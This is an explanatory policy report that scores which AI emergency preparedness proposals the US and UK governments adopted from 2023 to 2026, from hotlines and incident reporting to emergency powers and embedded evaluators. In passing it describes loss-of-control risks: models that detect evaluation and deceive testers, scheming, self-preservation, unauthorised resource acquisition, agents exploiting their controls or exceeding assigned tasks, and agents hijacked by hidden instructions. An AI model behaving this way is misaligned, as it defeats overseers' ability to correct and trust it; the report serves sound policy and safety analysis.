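# Which AI emergency preparedness proposals the US and UK governments adopted, 2023 to 2026

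## What think tanks asked governments to prepare, 2023 to 2026

AI emergency preparedness is the work a government does in advance so that it can quickly detect and respond to a dangerous event involving artificial intelligence. Governments have long had such plans for pandemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. From 2023, several research institutes and consultancies, most of them in London and Washington, argued that governments also needed plans for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them). Eight reports published between August 2023 and February 2026 contain their main requests to the British and American governments. The requests range from a telephone hotline to a legal power to cut off public access to a model.

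### What an AI emergency would be

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers "time-sensitive" threats to national security, which excludes slow harms such as a gradual loss of jobs. It examines three cases. In one, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that make it work and that let anyone with a copy run it. In another, users bypass the safeguards of a public model and use it to develop a biological weapon. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system.

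Loss of control is the least familiar of these. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote for it, an AI company uses its own models to speed up its research. One generation makes the work two to three times faster, and the next about ten times. Tests show that the newer model can tell when people are evaluating it and is close to being able to deceive them reliably. The company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful rival would otherwise overtake it. A few employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. All of this happens inside the company, so an official who watched only released products would miss it.

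The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, expressing the same worry about future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Other reports cover more conventional disasters, in which people use AI to disrupt a power grid or carry out an attack. Preparing for one kind of disaster does not necessarily prepare a government for the other.

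### Five functions

The requests fall under five functions, which also serve as the headings for scoring what governments later adopted. Monitoring means that officials track what frontier models can do and who is building them. Incident reporting is a duty or channel for telling government that an AI system has caused serious harm, or could have but did not (a near miss). Early warning means agreeing on signs of approaching trouble and having someone watch for them. Coordination between agencies means settling in advance who leads and who does what.

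Halting authority, the fifth, is a legal power to stop or restrict an AI system, its training, its release or the data centre running it. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a 2026 bill that would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the severity of the threat.

A country can have some of these functions and lack the rest. As The Future Society writes in *AI Security Policy*, "reporting is not response": a company may have to tell an agency that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but the agency may have no plan for what to do next.

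### Orders, statutes, amendments and private members' bills

The value of a request also depends on the legal instrument used to carry it out. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal departments. It can take effect immediately, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly. It generally cannot place new duties on private companies unless Congress has already granted a power to do so. A statute is a law passed by the legislature. It can bind companies directly and remains in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

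At a 2026 congressional hearing, a speaker described a new presidential order telling three departments to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. The speaker then discussed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has authority under a 2015 act. Tech Policy Press published the transcript as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

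In Britain, a proposal's chance of becoming law depends heavily on who puts it forward, because the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons. Government amendments, which are changes ministers propose to a bill already before Parliament, usually pass. Private members' bills, which come from MPs or peers who are not ministers, get little parliamentary time and most fail, though they can draw attention to an idea. These members can also propose amendments to government bills, but such amendments are unlikely to pass unless ministers accept them. Amendments of either kind could have been proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May 2026 that bill was at report stage in the Commons, where the whole House considers changes to a bill, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology.

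### The first requests, 2023 and 2024

The earliest of the eight reports, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), came out in August 2023, while the British government was preparing to host a global summit on AI safety. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent think tank concerned with extreme risks. The report made nine requests under three goals.

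The first goal was to give government more information about AI. Developers should report more to regulators about their models, and government should systematically collect and share analysis of incidents and measure trends such as job displacement. The proposal for model reporting was fairly specific. Developers would disclose a model's intended function, the computing power used to train it, its test results and details of its training data, and officials could consult all this in a central register.

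Under the second goal, good practice, they wanted impact assessments before a system's release, monitoring requirements after it, watermarks on AI-generated content, and training methods that protect privacy. The third goal, incentives and enforcement, came closest to compulsion. It included investment in AI assurance (ways for developers to demonstrate that a system is trustworthy) and "red lines" in critical infrastructure, under which autonomous agents would have no part in running functions like the power supply or the nuclear deterrent. They also asked policymakers to "explore" licensing, registration and liability. None of the nine requests concerned drills or a power to halt a system.

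CLTR took up incident reporting again in June 2024, shortly before a general election. It hoped the next government would act on the issue, Verdict reported in *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident*. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014, and noted that authorities in aviation and medicine routinely collect and investigate failures. He recommended that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) take three immediate steps: set up a system for government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services; commission regulators and consult experts to find the worst gaps; and build its own capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. None of these steps placed a new duty on companies. In March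 2024, Dixon and Frase (2024) had found a similar gap in the United States, reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that there was no concerted federal effort to compile AI incidents and learn from them.

The US State Department commissioned a much larger plan from Gladstone AI, a small company, and work began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), is dated 26 February 2024 and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people. It carried a disclaimer that its views were not those of the US government, a distinction that is easy to miss because the government commissioned it.

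Harris and colleagues proposed that, within one to three years, the president's administration create an "AI Observatory" to monitor the field, impose interim safeguards on developers, form an interagency task force to oversee those safeguards, and control the supply chain for advanced AI. The administration would also train officials, write contingency plans for particular scenarios, and develop a framework of warning signs. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with powers to make rules and license AI development and deployment. Congress would also establish criminal and civil liability, and could define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents that threatened irreversible harm to national security. A final stage would extend the regime abroad through treaties and an international agency.

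To judge how strict the controls should be, Harris and colleagues used what they called the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best then in existence. Their example set a target of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. They also suggested a computing power threshold just above what developers had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. An exchange in *On the Gladstone Report*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes clear that this threshold was also only an example and that the proposed agency would choose the real one. Much of the plan's reach would therefore have depended on the agency's judgement.

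Wasil and colleagues, writing in July 2024, asked for much less law. Their ten recommendations to the US government were:

- regular interviews with employees of frontier AI companies
- at least one hotline whose staff can recognise and respond to an AI emergency
- auditors inside companies whose systems bear on national security, with privileged access to information, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants
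- an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers
- more briefings, hearings and training
- formal plans for specific scenarios, possibly with triggers that say when each plan starts
- regular drills
- security for model weights before sufficiently capable systems exist
- a clearer division of responsibility between agencies
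- talks with other countries on prohibited uses and on fast communication in a crisis

The scenarios explain why these measures were chosen. The hotline would give alarmed employees someone to call, and the inspectors would examine models that the public has not seen. Security for weights has to come early because a government has far fewer options once a thief has a copy, since ordering the original developer to act cannot recall it. Like the British proposals of the time, the list does not include a power to halt a system.

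### From warning signs to emergency powers, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the proposals were more exact about what should happen in an emergency. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, an academic paper from March of that year, sets out the most precise reporting duty. Before releasing a frontier model, its provider would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model does not endanger national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, including near misses that harmed no one. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate containment and then obtain the access it needed to investigate the cause.

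Loss of control has no equally clear trigger. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research institute RAND on 30 July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Developers' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should start an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

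Somani and colleagues recommend that governments, with developers and others, establish a shared definition and criteria for detection, improve the flow of information (including on who holds computing resources), and create channels and protections for whistleblowers. They say only that governments should "consider" compulsory reporting. They assign rapid containment to developers, who should also write and rehearse escalation protocols.

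CLTR reached a different conclusion two months later, in a report aimed at the British government's long-delayed AI bill. (Longterm Wiki's *AI* page has a copy of CLTR's publication list, which dates the report to 30 September 2025.) CLTR argued that ministers lack the powers to intervene in a crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments are too fragile to replace them. Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, lists four objectives that CLTR took from British biological security policy: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Under CLTR's proposals, companies would have to report serious incidents, and the government would rehearse with the leading AI companies and publish a national AI security strategy. In a crisis, the government would have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary,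 restrict access to their models.

These were among the report's 34 proposals, according to TIME. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told the magazine that Britain's emergency laws, some of them decades old, were written without AI in mind. He feared that ministers would try to use them and find the levers "not really attached to anything". He also presented the plan as an alternative to the European Union's approach of regulating individual models. Britain would accept that more dangerous models will be in wider use than it would like, and prepare for the consequences.

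That is a reasonable compromise for a country with limited jurisdiction over the largest AI companies. A power to restrict access would help if criminals were using a public model to attack British hospitals, but it would help much less in the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, where the dangerous system is running inside an American company that has not released it.

Politics in Washington had turned against regulation by the time the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank there, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* on 20 November 2025. The paper therefore presents preparedness as a support for innovation, arguing that an AI disaster could do to the AI industry what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. Its 16 recommendations include adequate funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, which would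 become the lead agency for AI risks. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate the remaining work and report to Congress. The paper also calls for contingency plans, regular tabletop exercises (rehearsals in which participants talk through a simulated crisis), reviews after each incident, industry involvement in updating CISA's response playbooks, and a law to protect whistleblowers.

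CNAS expected voluntary information sharing to prove insufficient as companies had more to lose from openness. It recommended that the science office draw up a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing, to be used only if the voluntary arrangements failed.

The last of the eight reports, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, uses a method from the intelligence services called indications and warning. This meets a request by Harris and colleagues and fills a gap that Somani and colleagues had found. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory point to loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The report lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit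 of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour after release.

The evidence is then rated on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research settings. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 is a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, signs of strategic concealment, and three or more indicators together in a single case. At level 5, control has failed and corrective measures do not work. The institute had concluded from two earlier tabletop exercises that policymakers knew little about what loss of control would involve. The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but it attaches no legal consequences to any level.

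### From narrow to sweeping

The table runs roughly from narrow measures to sweeping powers. A narrow measure applies to a defined set of companies, takes effect only under defined conditions, leaves officials little discretion and imposes a limited obligation. A sweeping power lets officials decide when an emergency exists and order companies to do many different things.

| Request | Source | Companies bound | Trigger | Officials' discretion | Obligation on companies |
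|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drills, hotline, emergency unit | Wasil and colleagues | None | None | None over companies | None |
| Notice within 24 hours | *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* | Frontier AI providers | An event that weakens a claim in the provider's own safety file | Little | Notify an agency |
| Reports of serious incidents | CLTR (2025), in Gevao's summary | AI companies | A serious incident | Some, over what is "serious" | Report |
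| Model reporting | Janjeva and colleagues | AI developers | A new model | Some, over what to disclose | Supply documentation |
| Resident inspectors | Wasil and colleagues | Companies whose systems affect national security | None: a standing presence | Considerable, over whom to inspect and what to see | Admit auditors and give them access |
| Mandatory sharing and testing, in reserve | CNAS | Frontier AI developers | Voluntary arrangements prove inadequate | Considerable, since officials judge when that is so | Share information, undergo tests |
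| Licensing | Harris and colleagues | Developers above a line that the regulator draws | Development or deployment | Wide | Obtain permission, meet changing safeguards |
| Emergency powers | CLTR (2025), in Gevao's summary | AI companies | A crisis | Wide | Give information, follow directions, restrict access |

CLTR's 2025 report proposes a reporting duty, which belongs at the narrow end, and emergency powers, which belong at the other. The two should be scored separately because a government could adopt the duty and refuse the powers. The mandatory reporting that Somani and colleagues suggest governments consider also belongs near the narrow end, once someone has defined what companies must report. The Gladstone plan's emergency powers belong with CLTR's, though the plan gives less detail about what officials could order.

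### Where the reports agree and where they part

Nearly all the reports recommend that companies give government more information about incidents or risks, though Wasil and colleagues would gather it through interviews, inspectors and a hotline, without a reporting duty. From 2024 onwards, the reports also regularly recommend rehearsals. Somani and colleagues address this recommendation to developers, while Wasil and colleagues, CLTR and CNAS would have government take part. Most reports also recommend making clear who is in charge. Harris and colleagues propose a new regulator, Wasil and colleagues an emergency unit, CNAS an existing testing body, and CLTR, in 2024, a stronger central function within DSIT.

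The proposals differ on how far governments should go towards compulsion before an emergency. Somani and colleagues would have governments consider mandatory reporting, CNAS would have them draft a mandate but hold it back, and CLTR wants both a reporting duty and emergency powers in statute. CNAS has a reasonable argument for caution, since rules based on projections may be badly targeted and burdensome. But it also forecasts that voluntary sharing will weaken, which counts against waiting. A drafted mandate would still need Congress or an agency with the right powers to bring it into force, and that could take longer than the emergency lasts.

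The proposals also differ on whether governments should have the power to order a halt. Only the Gladstone plan and CLTR's 2025 report propose emergency powers over companies, and both leave much to officials' judgement, partly because nobody can list in advance the events that would justify using such powers. A precise trigger for loss of control is even harder to write because, as RAND found, experts disagree on the warning signs. The 24-hour duty avoids this problem by measuring each company against its own published or filed claims. That works for a duty to make a telephone call, but it is much more doubtful that a legislature would accept so low a trigger for an order to shut a model down, because a claim can weaken without anyone being in danger.

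## How adoption is scored

Each request gets a two-part score. The first part records the highest point it reached: enacted in law, ordered by the executive, agreed voluntarily, formally proposed, or refused. The second records its status on 4 December 2026: in force, not yet in force, weakened, revoked, pending, or lapsed. A bill that expired at the end of a legislature's session scores "formally proposed, lapsed". An order that a later president cancelled scores "ordered by the executive, revoked". If no official answered a request, its entry is left blank. A request counts as refused only if a government or legislature considered the idea and turned it down.

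The score needs both halves because governments can reverse what they have adopted. In American cybersecurity policy, for example, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to devise a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace, and a successor project, CSC 2.0, grades the commission's recommendations every year. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma (2025) rated about 35 per cent of the original 82 recommendations (29) as fully implemented, down from 48 per cent (39) a year earlier. Listing only what was ever achieved would miss this fall, and listing only what stands today would leave out ten measures that the government had once accepted.

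### What counts as a government act

Many recommendations bundle several acts together, so the first rule is to score separately any act that a government could perform without the others. For example, Wasil and colleagues ask for briefings, hearings, training and discussions in a single item, but a government could easily hold the hearings and never train anyone. The drawback is that this one easy item now produces four entries and can have more entries than a much more demanding request.

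The score also depends on the operative text (the statute, order or signed agreement), not the announcement, because summaries tend to overstate progress, even in careful documents. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of the commission's full list of 116 recommendations are implemented or nearly so, but the chart in the same report shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, a total of 79, or 68 per cent.

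"Agreed voluntarily" covers arrangements without legal force. These count toward the government's record if the government is a party to them, as with the White House accord and its provision for an external auditor. A company's own pledge goes in a separate column because no official decided on it, and the company can usually change it without official approval, though it may do more for safety than a weak law.

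### Embedded auditors, a worked example

Wasil and colleagues ask for government auditors inside AI companies, modeled on nuclear inspectors. This request involves two actions, placing the auditors and securing their privileged access.

Two years later the companies offered something similar. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised that the company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that his company would "do the same". No law required either promise. Both posts appear in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that a company follows its stated safety practices, to report incidents, and to help assess training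 as well as finished models.

The first headlines overstated what Anthropic had done. In Fortune, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the access as already granted, but Amodei had written that Anthropic would provide it. Scoring the promise as in force would require seeing the terms on which evaluators actually work.

Some of those terms are public for OpenAI, which signed agreements on 16 November with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter writer Zvi gives the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training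 in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that the company uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

This work is useful, but it gives the assessors much less access than an employee has. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal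 messages. Zvi adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list.

The limits on conversation matter most for people like the alarmed employees in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, who could have confided in an inspector in the building. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so a nervous employee might well stay quiet.

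OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

How all this scores depends on how one reads the original request.

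| Reading of the request | What the companies' action earns | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Government places auditors in companies | Nothing | Government |
| Outside auditors have employee-level access, whoever sends them | OpenAI: agreed voluntarily, weakened | Company |
| Outsiders examine some internal models and records | OpenAI: agreed voluntarily, in force | Company |

The top row is the right measure of what governments adopted, because Wasil and colleagues asked for government auditors. The middle row is the fairest test of Altman's promise. Under the rules, its score depends on the signed terms, which are narrower than the pledge, though a reader who takes OpenAI at its word that this is a first phase might prefer "not yet in force". The bottom row is too loose to be very useful, since AI companies were already bringing in outside researchers to test their models before the pledge.

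In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord gets its own score as an agreement with government, and Illinois's audit requirement gets one as a state law, but neither makes Altman's pledge a government act.

### Thirty-four proposals or four

The choice of unit can greatly change an adoption rate. CLTR's 2025 report, for example, makes 34 proposals under four objectives. Suppose, for illustration, that ministers adopted three proposals and that every objective contains more than three. Counted by proposal, the adoption rate would be about 9%. Counted by objective, it would be zero if every proposal under an objective had to be adopted, but could be as high as 75% if one were enough.

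| Way of counting | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each proposal separately | 3 of 34 | 9% |
| By objective, where one adopted proposal is enough, and the three fall under different objectives | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| By objective, where one adopted proposal is enough, and all three fall under the same objective | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| By objective, where every proposal under it is necessary | 0 of 4 | 0% |

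The government's actions are the same in every row that involves the same three proposals, yet a minister could truthfully claim progress on three-quarters of CLTR's objectives while a critic could truthfully complain that 91 per cent of its proposals had made no progress.

Counting every proposal separately can also be misleading. If ministers adopted 30 of the 34 proposals but refused the four that mattered most in a crisis, the adoption rate would be 88 per cent, but they might still have no power to restrict access to a dangerous model.

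The European Commission (2026) reviewed progress on 58 of its digital policy recommendations by grouping them into 21 thematic areas and grading each area on a four-step scale from no progress to significant progress. This is much easier to read than 58 grades, but each area contains nearly three recommendations on average, so a single grade can cover one that a government carried out and another that it ignored.

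For AI preparedness, it is better to score each act separately, group the acts under the five functions, and give no overall percentage. Readers can then see, for example, that a government has adopted incident reporting but refused halting authority, which an average would hide.

### Two government trackers

The Solarium project has the more developed system, which places each recommendation in one of five categories. Ma's counts for October 2025 cover both the original report and the commission's later white papers.

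| Category | What it means | Recommendations (of 116) |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | A law has passed, the president has issued an order, or officials have taken other definitive action | 42 (36%) |
| Nearing implementation | A bill or order has a clear path to approval, or law or policy covers part of the request | 37 (32%) |
| On track | Officials or legislators are considering it, or there are measurable signs of progress | 18 (16%) |
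| Progress limited | Nobody has rejected it, but no bill or known policy work contains it | 13 (11%) |
| Significant barriers | Movement is unlikely soon, though a crisis could revive it | 6 (5%) |

The top category combines statutes and presidential orders, which is a serious drawback for AI policy because so much of it has depended on orders that a new president can cancel. There is also no category for recommendations that the government has refused. Ma notes that Congress has shown no interest in giving each chamber a single cybersecurity committee, but that idea remains listed in case this changes. The project advocates for the recommendations as well as grading them, so it has some reason to keep them on the list.

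The scorecard has a column for every year from 2021 to 2025, and a recommendation's grade can go down as well as up. Recording these declines is the feature most worth copying. In the latest reversal, which Ma calls unprecedented, nearly a quarter of the recommendations that had been fully implemented lost that status.

A single downward step on the Solarium scale would not show whether a measure had been revoked or weakened. The Biden administration re-established a centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, and in August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced its closure. The two-part scale records that as "ordered by the executive, revoked". CISA still exists, but the White House proposed cutting its budget by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third, and the homeland security secretary let several of its contracts lapse. A recommendation to strengthen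 CISA would score "weakened".

The British government follows up the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations differently. In July 2025 it published an update on the Inquiry's first set, which covers resilience and preparedness (UK government, 2025). Most entries describe work done and planned. Two entries, on simplifying the structures for civil emergencies and on publishing regular reports about preparedness, are marked "recommendation closed".

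"Closed" means that the government, judging its own performance, considers its work on a recommendation finished. The Inquiry may not have got what it asked for. For the reports, there is something definite to check, because a minister made a statement to Parliament on 8 July 2025 and the government undertook to make one every year. Simpler structures are harder to verify, because the evidence offered is a new ministerial committee and refreshed arrangements for overseeing each catastrophic risk, and whether these amount to a simplification is a matter of opinion.

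A substitute does not count as adoption of the original proposal, as the entry on a national strategy shows. The Inquiry recommended one strategy for civil emergencies across the whole United Kingdom. Ministers answered that a single document would be unwieldy and would not suit the division of responsibilities with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They said that the Resilience Action Plan, internal plans for each catastrophic risk and the national risk assessment together covered every aspect of the recommendation. They may be right about the substance, but under the scoring rules the single strategy was refused, and the Action Plan gets its own entry.

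The British approach's strength is follow-up over time. In July 2025 the government promised a national pandemic exercise for that autumn. A year later, in its first implementation report on the Action Plan, the UK government (2026) stated that it had held the largest such exercise in the country's history, so a reader can match the promise to the event. In the same report, the government also claimed "significant improvements" in line with the Inquiry's recommendations, but that claim gives a reader much less to check.

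### A match does not show influence

A law may resemble a proposal without having been influenced by it. Officials may have been working on the idea before the report came out, or the law and the proposal may both draw on an older source or respond to the same event. The Covid-19 update includes a possible example, since the ministerial committee that helped to close the first recommendation dates from July 2024, six months before the government published its response to the Inquiry.

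Political scientists have struggled for decades to trace the origins of policy ideas and measure who influenced decisions. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that searching for an idea's origin leads to an infinite regress, because there is always an earlier version. Donald Abelson, in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), compared how often American and Canadian think tanks appeared in the media and testified before legislators. These figures are easy to collect, but he cautioned that they measure visibility rather than influence over decisions.

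A more modest approach is to grade the evidence for each claim of influence separately from the adoption score. There are three grades:

- **Similar content:** the official measure resembles the proposal, and nothing else connects them.
- **Citation:** the official text, or the politician who sponsored it, cites the report.
- **Traced wording:** drafts, correspondence or interviews show how language from the report entered the official text.

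A citation can overstate influence, because a sponsor may have decided first and looked for support afterwards. Traced wording is the strongest evidence of the three, but it shows only where the words came from, and a government might have passed much the same law with different wording. The grades can also understate influence, because a private briefing may change a minister's mind and leave no public trace. A grade of "similar content" therefore means that the evidence of influence is weak, not that the think tank had none.

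The proposal for embedded evaluators gets only that lowest grade. Amodei's plan resembles the request that Wasil and colleagues made in 2024, but they took the model from nuclear safety, and Amodei could have found it there too. He gave other reasons for changing his position: AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

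## US presidential orders, plans and agreements

Since 2023, the White House has tried several times to prepare for AI emergencies, and whether its measures stayed in force has depended heavily on who was president. Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report to the government. Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. Starting in June 2026, he introduced his own arrangements for testing, audits and incident reporting, none of which places a legal duty on AI companies.

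### Developers' reports under Biden

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part applied to private companies under the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey manufacturers. The order gave the department 90 days to start requiring information from AI developers.

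Developers had to report any large training run they were conducting or planning, and how they protected it against theft and sabotage. They had to state who owned and held the resulting weights and how those people secured them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. These tests included checks of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

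The duty began at 10²⁶ computing operations for training a model, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that capacity, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. At the efficiencies developers usually achieve, it would take roughly a month.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The duty was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. It was also narrow, because a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a model just below any such threshold might be more harmful than one just above it.

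In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would report what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

On 30 October 2024, the White House said that companies had already notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. It did not publish these reports, and the Defense Production Act restricts the release of companies' confidential information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how complete the reports were or whether officials acted on them.

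Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended Commerce's instruction to collect reports. The proposed rule never took effect. On 23 January he signed another order that told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and called for an action plan. The new order's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, describes the earlier policies as barriers to American innovation. The revocation did not change the 1950 act, and no court had ruled against the reporting duty, so ending it was a political choice.

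Biden's order gave the government advance knowledge of what companies were building by requiring them to disclose planned training runs and test results. Even if it had stayed in force, it would not have required them to report incidents, such as an agent escaping during a test.

### The 2024 national security memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, a directive to the defence, intelligence and other security agencies. It divided responsibility for testing AI models among several agencies. The new AI Safety Institute became the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and helps protect government networks, would run classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency would test for nuclear and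 radiological dangers.

The memorandum also created a coordination group of chief AI officers from the security agencies, mainly to harmonise how those agencies acquired, approved and used AI. The group was quite different from the forecasting and emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues had requested three months earlier.

Trump's revocation order of 20 January 2025 did not name the memorandum, but it directed his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. It is unconfirmed whether the coordination group survived that review. An order Trump signed in June 2026 brought back the idea of classified cyber testing by the NSA, but this does not show that the memorandum remained in force.

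### What agencies did with the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the government's AI website, presents the plan as a strategy for winning a global race, with pillars on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A small part of the plan covers emergency preparedness.

The plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, work with industry to include AI in the standards and methods that incident response teams use. CISA would revise its playbooks so that officials dealing with a cyber incident consulted AI specialists, and the security agencies would encourage companies to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems. The plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where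 operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings, and directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

NIST has done the most visible work on the first item. On 14 May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises them. Responders can often contain a break-in on an ordinary computer by disconnecting the machine, but an AI agent with access to several services may continue operating elsewhere, so they also need to revoke its credentials and permissions. AI incidents are also hard to reproduce, because a system may behave differently under similar conditions. Participants recommended common reporting formats, better preservation of evidence, and tabletop exercises in which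 an agent fails.

On 16 October 2026, before the workshop report came out, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind. The agencies advise companies to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, score the severity of incidents, hold drills, use independent external auditors, and give outsiders a way to report problems. They say a company should start or resume a training run only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them.

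Their definitions may matter more than the advice, because they could give a later reporting duty a fairly exact trigger, which Somani and colleagues had found missing in 2025. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security. The AI system is therefore the source of the incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in a conventional cyber incident. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

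If criminals hijack an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the attack would not count primarily as a control incident. Officials would have to rely on ordinary cybersecurity reporting to learn of it, even if it did the same damage as a control incident.

In November 2025, CNAS described the Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that left gaps in coverage and open questions about implementation and authority. The criticism about implementation applies less now, because NIST has held the workshop, the agencies have agreed on definitions and published detailed practices, and further updates to federal cybersecurity guidance are planned. It is harder to confirm whether CISA has revised its playbooks or whether the information-sharing centre has opened.

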